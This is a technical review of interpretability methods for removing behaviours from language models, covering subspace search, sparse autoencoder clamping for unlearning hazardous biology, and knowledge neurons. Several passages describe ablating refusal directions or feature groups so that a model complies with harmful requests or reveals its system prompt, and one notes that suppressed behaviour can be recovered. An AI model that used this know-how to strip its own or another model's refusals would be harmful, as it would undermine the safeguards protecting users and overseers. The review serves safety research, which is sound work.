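A subspace can produce the right counterfactual answer and also change many other answers, because the objective above doesn't penalize side effects. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested for this with the attributes of cities and other entities in Llama2-7B. To find a subspace for the continent, they might run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and swap in the subspace's values from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They would then make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". If the subspace holds only the continent, the answer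 should stay "French".

Multi-task DAS puts both requirements into training. If a city has m other attributes, the objective becomes

L = L(the continent changes to Asia) + (1/m) Σⱼ L(attribute j keeps its value).

The first term corresponds to efficacy and the second to specificity. Swapping more dimensions generally improved efficacy but reduced specificity. With ordinary DAS, swapping a subspace learned for any one attribute of a city also tended to change the city's continent and time zone. The multi-task version largely prevented this and needed only about 4% of the residual stream's dimensions. That is roughly 160 directions, compared with the single direction used to suppress refusal.

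All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating some pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude. The model may store these attributes together, in which case a better search wouldn't help. The layer also matters. At layer 8, intervening on the subspace for a city's country changed the country fairly reliably but left the other attributes unchanged only about half the time, compared with about 80% at layer 16. A developer who chose the layer only by how reliably the country changed might choose one that is too early.

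The second term protects only the attributes that someone has listed, so the subspace for a city's continent could also encode the city's climate or cuisine.

### From swapping a value to removing a behavior

Interchange interventions give a variable a different value, whereas removal should leave the model without the behavior on every input. Geiger, Huang and their colleagues tested only interchange interventions, and a subspace that works well for those can work badly for removal.

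Suppose a model flatters the user when 2a + b is above zero, where a is the coordinate DAS found and b is a second copy of the same information elsewhere in the activation. Both equal 1 when the model is about to flatter and −1 when it isn't. Replacing a in a flattering reply with its value from an honest one changes the sum from 3 to −1, so the flattery stops and the swap counts as a success. Erasing a by setting it to zero only lowers the sum to 1, so the model still flatters. The swap succeeds because it makes 2a negative enough to outweigh b.

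A developer who wants to use a DAS subspace for removal would need to add several things. One is a fixed replacement value, because a deployed model has no source input to copy from. The average over inputs without the behavior, μ₋, is a natural choice:

x′ = x − UUᵀx + UUᵀμ₋.

In the example, this sets a to −1 and stops the flattery. Marshall and colleagues applied the same correction to refusal, but here it is extended to a whole subspace. A variable such as the continent has no "absent" value, and the average over all continents may not correspond to anything the model ever represents.

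Training should also use this replacement instead of the swap, so that it selects directions that work for removal. The objective needs a penalty for changing answers to ordinary inputs and to requests close to the target, similar to the second term of multi-task DAS. Finally, DAS learns a subspace for one layer and usually one token position. The behavior may also depend on information at other positions, and later layers may restore what the edit removed. In either case, a developer would have to repeat the edit or the search at other layers or positions.

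### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that swapping activations in a subspace can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace. In such cases, the learned direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the variable but doesn't affect anything later in the model, and a dormant part, which could change the output but stays the same across natural inputs.

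Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let the horizontal coordinate be disconnected and let the output equal the vertical coordinate, which is 0 on every natural input. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). The learned direction is the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The source extends 1/√2 along v and the base extends −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 times v:

x′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

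| Part swapped | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Horizontal coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Vertical coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal swap has an effect. It turns a difference that doesn't affect the model's output into a signal that has never occurred at this location in the model. Distributed alignment search may well find such a diagonal direction, since its objective rewards any swap that produces the right answer.

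This matters for removal as well. Makelov and colleagues give a network with three neurons that copies its input: h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Swapping along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) changes the output exactly as swapping h₃ would. If one instead erases v, the activation becomes (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output is

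2 · (−x/2) + x = 0.

The behavior seems to be gone, but h₃ still holds x. The erasure canceled it by writing an opposing signal to h₂, whose size depends on h₁. If an unusual input made h₁ 0 and h₃ x, the edited network would output x again. If h₁ were x and h₃ were 0, it would output −x instead of 0. Erasing an illusory direction can therefore pass an efficacy test and then fail, or do new damage, on inputs where the usual correlations don't hold.

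Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to learn one direction in the activations of layer 8's MLP block for the position of the repeated name. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. They also learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

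The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name, as intended.

| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
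| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP behaves much like the diagonal in the small example. Swapping the activation along it has a sizable effect, but swapping the whole activation doesn't shift the output the intended way, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all its effect when its disconnected part is removed. That comparison is a little less clean because no direction in the stream is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if it could influence where the three heads that copy the right name attend.

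They then repeated the search with random weights in the MLP block, scaled to give outputs of a similar size. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. A direction like this apparently depends less on what the block has learned than on the block's position between the components that write the signal and those that read it. If so, many MLP blocks could contain such a direction.

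### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how the network represents information.

Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test based on the connected part also rejects directions that everyone considers faithful. In the three-neuron network, later computation depends only on the component along r = (0, 2, 1)/√5. Swapping along the projection of a direction v onto r, without rescaling it, keeps a fraction (v · r)² of the full effect. This fraction is only 20% for h₃, the neuron the network actually uses, but 40% for the illusory direction, so the test ranks the two the wrong way around. Both projections lie along r, so rescaling them to length one gives both the full effect, and the test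 then accepts both. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong that rescaling would make matters worse.

Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The objection is weaker for GPT-2. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code did rescale the projections, and the connected part of the MLP direction still kept less than a third of the effect. The whole-activation swap and the random weights also provide evidence independent of this test.

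Wu and colleagues also argue that an accuracy of 4.2% means DAS found nothing in the MLP, and that a percentage reduction in preference exaggerates small effects. In their example, a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which reduces the preference by about 50% but doesn't change the answer. This criticism of the measure is fair, but the actual change was larger than in their example. On average the unedited model favored the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would lower that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components normally share such a signal, so three contributions of this size could change the answer.

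The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could produce one memorized answer, so success shows little about how the model stores facts. The name experiment doesn't have this problem because its test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

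The remaining disagreement is partly about which units are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the three-neuron network can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. Calling it illusory therefore assumes that the original neurons are meaningful units. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they argue is unnatural because blocks and heads do different enough work. For someone removing a behavior, whether the edit will work on new inputs matters more than whether the direction is called illusory, and a direction that relies on a disconnected part gives reason to doubt that it will.

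### Activations that no input produces

Dormant directions are one instance of a more general problem. An interchange intervention combines values that the model really produced, but that it may never produce together. For example, if natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk.

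In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (November 2025) found that boundless DAS, mean-difference patching, and sparse autoencoder reconstruction all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if it lies along directions that later layers ignore, but harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not.

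They built a small example in which adding the mean difference between classes A and B to an activation from class B makes the network answer A. For one of the two kinds of class B input, the change comes entirely from a neuron that is never active on real members of either class, so getting the predicted answer doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A. In an extended version, the same edit produces an unexpected third answer, C, once a separate context value exceeds 0.75, whereas without the edit the value would have to be at least 1. Someone who tested only low context values would miss this side effect.

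As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of all the variables, and call the result h*. They then minimize

L = L_DAS + ε · [½‖x′ − h*‖² − ½cos(x′, h*)],

which favors swaps that land near real activations. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version restricted to the learned subspace also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across those runs, greater divergence in training went with lower accuracy on the new classes.

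To remove a behavior, h* could be an average over similar inputs on which the behavior is absent. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to natural activations lowers the risk but does not eliminate it, because a small shift can still activate a silent pathway.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find only variables that occupy a linear subspace. Models may store some information in other ways, which a more flexible, nonlinear map could capture. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the resulting alignment would mean very little. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, one can align essentially any algorithm with any network that gives the same answers. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that, for every possible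 output, each layer has some activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then use the activation to identify the input and choose a replacement that yields whatever answer the algorithm requires, regardless of how the network computes its answers.

Their experiments used the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a reversible neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a rotation, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. In the small network that compares pairs of objects, the nonlinear map also worked nearly perfectly in every layer, whereas the rotation had failed in the third layer. High accuracy with such a flexible map therefore can't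 help a developer decide where to intervene.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. These results also support the linear version of DAS more than they undermine it, although a rotation can overfit too. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, accuracy was no better than guessing with a small hidden layer, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The larger layer contained more random structure for the search to fit.

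### Telling a used subspace from an unused one

An untrained copy of the model is a useful control for distributed alignment search (DAS). If DAS scores as well on the untrained copy as on the trained model, its score isn't evidence of anything the model learned. It is equally important to test DAS on new examples that differ in wording as well as content. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when the training set contains only a few names.

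Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers send forward at a token position has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP block. If swapping a direction inside a component has a large effect but swapping the whole component has none, the direction may be an illusion, though the component could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel.

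The strongest check is to trace which components write to the subspace and which read from it. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues separately calculated the direction that most affects where the name-copying heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, so two methods that make different assumptions agree on what the model uses. The heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the signal also write along the DAS direction.

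When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave an accuracy of 70%. A direction confined to any single head in that layer gave 0%, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head that scores 0% could still contribute substantially. Even so, one direction in the stream captures most of the signal, and disabling one or two heads in that layer would probably leave much of it in place.

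None of these checks replaces a test of the removal itself, on new inputs that include some without the usual cues for the behavior.

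## Does clamping sparse autoencoder features remove only what the features name?

Clamping a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature usually does not remove only what the feature is named for. Unlike distributed alignment search, which looks for a variable chosen in advance, an SAE finds thousands of unlabeled features that people or language models name afterward. In an early test on hazardous knowledge, setting a relevant feature to zero had almost no effect. Forcing features to strongly negative values worked but had side effects. Later methods reduce those side effects mainly by leaving ordinary inputs alone, not by making the edit more precise.

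### How clamping works

An SAE attaches to one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. Each v is one feature's decoder direction, a vector of length one in the model's activation space. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, give the training loss as

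‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features at a time. Neither term mentions concepts or behaviors, so nothing in training requires a feature to match something a developer would want to remove.

Clamping feature f at a value α takes four steps: encode x, overwrite z_f with α, decode, and add back the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The unchanged terms cancel, which leaves

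x′ = x + (α − z_f) v_f.

Clamping moves the activation along a single direction, v_f. If α is zero, it subtracts z_f v_f, the amount the encoder attributes to the feature. Directional ablation would subtract the activation's entire component along v_f, whatever its source.

Suppose an SAE has a feature for virology with direction v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and one for medicine with direction v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On some text, the features activate at 3 and 5. If the decoder bias b_dec is zero, the reconstruction is (6, 4, 0). The model's actual activation is (7, 4, 2), so the error is (1, 0, 2).

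| Edit | Result | Amount along v₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 4, 2) | 7 |
| Clamp virology to 0 | (4, 4, 2) | 4 |
| Clamp virology to −4 | (0, 4, 2) | 0 |
| Directional ablation along v₁ | (0, 4, 2) | 0 |
| Clamp virology to −20 | (−16, 4, 2) | −16 |

Clamping to zero leaves 4 units along v₁. Three come from the medicine feature, and keeping them helps specificity. The fourth comes from the error term and reduces efficacy if it belongs to the unwanted knowledge.

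Without the error added back, the model would have to run on the SAE's approximation, which could harm its answers even if no feature had been changed. But adding it back also preserves any part of the unwanted behavior that the SAE missed. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behavior suppressed by a clamp could often be recovered while the clamped features stayed near their set values. For refusal, most of the recovery came through the part of the activation outside the SAE's reconstruction. They searched for such recoveries deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often a suppressed behavior returns in ordinary use.

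### An early test on hazardous biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, as a proxy for this knowledge. The first model, gemma-2b-it, answered 44% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four options.

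The first experiment used a single feature that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The unedited model gave the right answer a probability above 99%, and clamping the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. Clamping it to values between 0 and −5 still changed very little. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave one wrong answer a probability above 99%.

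Feature activations are never negative in normal use, and this one's highest value on the benchmark was 10.88. Clamping it at −20 therefore goes beyond removing the feature and pushes the activation far in the opposite direction, much like steering against the concept. The edited model was wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, close to the roughly 18 expected from guessing, but in the original order it was confidently wrong, whereas a model that had simply lost the knowledge would be uncertain. Farrell and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an edit destroys information or substitutes new information. The demonstration covers one feature and one question, so other features may need different values.

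The feature's name also suggests a side effect that the experiment could not detect. Natural selection is an ordinary part of biology, so a clamp strong enough to change the answer about bats would probably also impair answers to harmless questions about evolution. Farrell and colleagues tested for side effects with questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, and found no drop in accuracy down to a clamp of −30. They chose these subjects for being unrelated to the target, so the test is a weak check for damage to related knowledge.

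They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features in a second model, gemma-2-2b-it. Clamping more features made the model's predictions on ordinary web text worse, but accuracy on the unrelated questions did not change consistently. They compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that distorts a model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but it harmed predictions on web text less.

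Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' decoder directions mattered. Whenever a selected feature was active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage, as one would expect if the original directions carry that knowledge. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, possibly because the encoder only detected biology and any large change to the activations then disrupted the answer.

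### Clamping only when the context calls for it

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature wherever it was active, regardless of the surrounding text. The natural selection feature was also weakly active on web text about survival and advantages, so the clamp could disturb an article that had nothing to do with biology. Muhamed and colleagues addressed this with dynamic SAE guardrails, which first check how much of an input activates the selected features. They calculate

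ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one selected feature is active) / (all tokens),

and intervene only if ρ exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile for Wikipedia text, so about 5% of such text would trigger it. When an input does trigger it, the guardrails clamp every selected feature on every token, including tokens on which the feature was inactive. They therefore intervene on fewer inputs than the earlier method but more heavily on each one.

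Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tested two other conditional methods. "Clamp Prime" clamps a selected feature only if it exceeds a slightly higher threshold. "Refusal Clamp" uses the biology features only as a trigger and clamps a different feature, which an automatic labeling system had associated with refusal.

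| Study and method | Hazardous biology questions correct | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues: original model | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamping wherever a feature is active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues: original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

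The two halves of the table aren't comparable. Muhamed and colleagues scored only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, so that model starts at 100%. Khoriaty and colleagues scored all the biology questions and used the base version of the model, without instruction training.

In the first study, the guardrails were much more effective than RMU, bringing accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. They lowered accuracy on general questions about as much as RMU did, since the gap of 0.13 percentage points is less than one question out of 305. In the second study, clamping made the model forget slightly more than RMU did, though Clamp Prime's advantage is small enough to be noise. Clamping also lowered accuracy on general questions by 2 to 4 points, while RMU did not lower it. Whether conditional clamping beats fine-tuning thus seems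 to depend on the implementation and tuning of each method.

Refusal Clamp's effect is hard to explain from the names of its features. It set the refusal feature to a large negative value, which one might expect to make refusals less likely, not to remove knowledge of biology. In a small trial with adversarial prompts, the edited model produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. Refusal Clamp may therefore have scored low because it disrupted the model and left it unable to answer, rather than because it selectively removed a concept.

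Both studies also leave open how clamping affects answers about harmless biology. Khoriaty and colleagues used safe biology texts to choose features that respond mainly to hazardous texts, which should help preserve those answers. But both groups measured retained ability mostly on the same four subjects as Farrell and colleagues, so the scores would hardly change even if a student's question about viral genes triggered the clamp.

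A more recent method no longer clamps features at all. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a simple classifier on SAE features to detect when a model is entering a forbidden topic. When the classifier triggers, the system answers "I don't know", and otherwise the original model responds unchanged. Leakage can then come only from missed detections, and damage only from false alarms. If L is the greatest possible leakage and U the greatest possible damage, the averages satisfy

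leakage ≤ (share of forbidden cases missed) × L

damage ≤ (share of permitted cases flagged) × U.

On a cybersecurity version of the benchmark, this sharply reduced accuracy and kept the MMLU score within 1% of the original. Such a system controls access to knowledge rather than removing it. Clamping does the same, because it leaves the weights unchanged and anyone who has them can run the model without the edit.

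### Adding a concept and removing one

Much of the dispute over whether SAEs are useful for control is about adding a concept to a model's answers. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for doing this on lists of 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

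| Method | Average steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| Adding a mean-difference direction | 0.239 |
| Adding an SAE feature's direction | 0.165 |

Inaccurate names could explain part of the SAEs' poor result. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of the features, which tend to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. But a feature can also be a good sign that a concept is present without being a good way to control it. Choosing features with labeled examples raised the SAEs' score for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

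Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the features whose activity best predicted a tag. They also required some evidence that a feature affects the model's output, though dropping this requirement made little difference. Steering with these features scored below prompting, but for several of the sites it came close to the LoRA result from AxBench.

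AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether an SAE offers a good feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the best matches and tested those. A developer who wants to control a specific behavior usually has to start with the concept, as AxBench does. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the simpler Stack Exchange tags, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but AxBench describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Their results do show that well-chosen features can have the effects their labels suggest, but they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed models.

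Success at adding a concept is weak evidence of success at removing it. A developer can add baseball to an answer with a single sufficiently strong direction, but removing it requires blocking every direction that could bring it up. Adding a direction also works when the encoder detects nothing, whereas clamping a feature to zero has no effect if the feature is already inactive.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, treat the two tasks differently. They learn one vector w from labeled examples, but use it in two ways:

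adding: x′ = x + αw (plus a learned constant)

suppressing: x′ = x − w · max(0, wᵀx) / ‖w‖²

The second formula ablates the concept's direction only when the activation points toward the concept. In tests of suppression, trained interventions withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a plain instruction to avoid the concept. So prompting, which is better at adding concepts, may not be better at removing them when users try to get around the suppression. But these interventions were trained with labels, so the result isn't evidence that SAE features work as well.

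Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested removal with SAE features directly. They compared the features with what they call neurons, which are the individual coordinates of a layer's hidden state. Each experiment tried to stop a model from recognizing one category, such as sports news, without affecting its recognition of the others. They either set the relevant units to zero or damped them according to how typical each activation was of the target category. The damping formula is

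z′ = (1 − π) z, where π = p(z | target) / Σ_c p(z | c).

If an activation of 10 has a probability density of 0.06 on sports news and a total of 0.04 across the other categories, then π is 0.6 and the activation shrinks to 4. The scores below are the drop in accuracy on the target category minus the average drop on the other categories, so a higher score means a more selective intervention. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,000 features.

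| Categories | Edit | Hidden-state coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Set to zero | 0.115 | 0 |
| Parts of speech | Damp | 0.224 | 0.302 |
| News topics | Set to zero | 0.096 | 0.602 |
| News topics | Damp | 0.347 | 0.601 |

Across all their comparisons on this model, damping was more selective with SAE features than with coordinates in 38 of 40 cases. Setting whole features to zero was more selective in only 19 of 40, no better than chance. On news topics, for example, zeroing features was as selective as damping them but did more general harm, raising perplexity by 4.8 instead of 0.2. Hidden-state coordinates are a weak baseline because they need not have any special meaning, and MLP neurons might have done better.

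Zeroing performs poorly partly because many features are active for several categories. In a smaller SAE, about 18% of the 80 most active features for each part of speech were common to all four, compared with about 38% for coordinates. These shared features may still have different typical values for each category, and damping, unlike zeroing, can use those differences.

### Two groups of refusal features

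Refusal tests whether features can separate closely related behaviors. Sharma and colleagues had found that erasing a plane for one category of refusal usually changed the other categories almost as much. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, November 2026) reported a cleaner separation in Gemma-2-9B-IT between two groups of SAE features, one related to refusing harmful requests and the other to refusing questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is.

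At layer 20 of 42, ablating the first group reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the second group reduced refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests were still at 95%. Ablating random features had no effect. The two kinds of refusal may be easier to separate than the categories Sharma and colleagues studied. The directions that distinguish each kind from ordinary questions were about 75 degrees apart, so by the cos²θ rule, erasing one would remove about 6% of the other's squared length.

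The separation depended on the layer. A language model rated each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. Ablating the first group at layer 20 raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points and with questions about the model by only 0.05. At layer 31, the increases were 0.75 and 0.65. The leading features at layer 31 concerned apologies and warnings, which are common to many kinds of refusal, while those at earlier layers were more closely tied to the content of the request.

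The effect also depends on what counts as refusal. Ablating the second group at layer 20 mostly turned formal refusals into softer deflections, and compliance rose by only 0.20 points, which could be chance. With only 10 to 20 requests of each kind, the spillover at layer 31 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.35 points.

Few of the features had names that matched the behavior. Among the 15 highest-ranked features in each group, only three in the first group related directly to harm, and only two in the second related directly to the model itself. Others concerned programming, biological procedures or the format of questions and answers. Ablating a whole group could affect one kind of refusal selectively even though most of these features were named for something else. Khindkar and Povarova didn't test whether the model became worse at programming or biology.

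### Why a feature may be the wrong unit

A feature's name usually comes from the texts on which the feature is most active, so it describes what the encoder detects but not everything that changes when one edits the decoder direction. Features may also differ from the concepts people have in mind, for several reasons that stem from the training loss.

Splitting occurs when an SAE represents a broad concept with several narrower features. For biology, it might have separate features for viruses, cell cultures and natural selection. Clamping only one leaves the others active, but clamping them all combines their side effects. Larger SAEs have more room for such narrow features. Fereidouni and colleagues found that larger SAEs had fewer features common to several categories, so each edit may be more precise, but the developer has more features to find.

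Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a text contains the insult "idiot". Let the general direction for insults be (1, 0) and the direction for this word be (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs it perfectly with two active features, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "idiot" feature instead has the direction (1, 1)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, for a penalty of λ. The second solution has a lower loss, and in it the specific feature has absorbed the general one. The "insults" feature then stays inactive on "idiot" but is still active on other insults. Clamping it to zero removes less than its name implies, and clamping the "idiot" feature also removes part of the general concept.

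Some concepts may have no feature at all. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction p of activations, with strength s along a direction perpendicular to everything else. Giving it a feature reduces the average reconstruction error by ps² and adds pλ to the sparsity term, so the loss improves by

p(s² − λ).

An SAE with a limited number of features will mostly learn concepts that are common or strong. It could easily leave out rare hazardous knowledge, which would then stay in the error term, with no named feature to clamp.

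Finally, superposition means that decoder directions overlap. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* describes a related problem in image generators. That 2026 paper notes that SAE training doesn't force concepts apart, so suppressing a feature that several concepts share can damage the ones a developer wants to keep. Even when two concepts have separate features, clamping one from z_f to α changes the amount along the other's direction by

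(α − z_f) cos θ.

If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with its neighbor's, clamping the feature from 5 to 0 lowers the amount along the neighbor by 1.5, and clamping it from 5 to −20 lowers that amount by 7.5. Strongly negative values make up for missed or absorbed parts of a concept, but they also do more damage to neighboring features.

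## What does knowledge editing show about where to intervene?

Research on knowledge editing suggests that where a fact shows up most clearly in a model is a poor guide to where to edit it. Edits at many layers can make a model give a new answer, so an edit can succeed without removing the old fact. Facts make a good test case because they have definite right answers, so researchers can check whether an edit carries over to rephrased questions and leaves similar facts unchanged.

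### Knowledge neurons

The most direct component-level approach is to find the neurons that produce a fact and switch them off. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this in BERT, which has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded along the way:

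score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0).

By this formula, the score is simply the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron, so neurons with good backups score too low.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They discarded any that did not recur across most wordings of the same fact, since those probably responded to the wording. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

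Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by 1.5%. The search therefore found neurons that affect the right answer's probability, but a 29% reduction often leaves the model's answer unchanged. If "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.90, the reduction leaves it at 0.64, still more than all the alternatives combined.

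They also tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they identified the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts and set the vectors that these neurons write to zero.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
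| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The damage to other relations was small, but the evidence of removal is weaker than it looks. A perplexity of 1,450 is about as uncertain as a random choice among 1,450 words, so BERT could barely predict people's birthplaces or occupations even before the edit. Citizenship, the relation it predicted best, also changed least.

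In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But it also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require them ("scattered rioting" is correct). Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, rather than storing grammatical rules or knowledge.

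Suppression also rarely changed the model's choices. In the grammar tests, the share of correct choices fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended new fact between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

### Rewriting one entry in one layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an edit that leaves every neuron running and changes what one MLP block writes for one subject. They chose the block with causal tracing, which takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and runs the model three times:

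1. Run the model normally and save all its activations. It should answer "Seattle".
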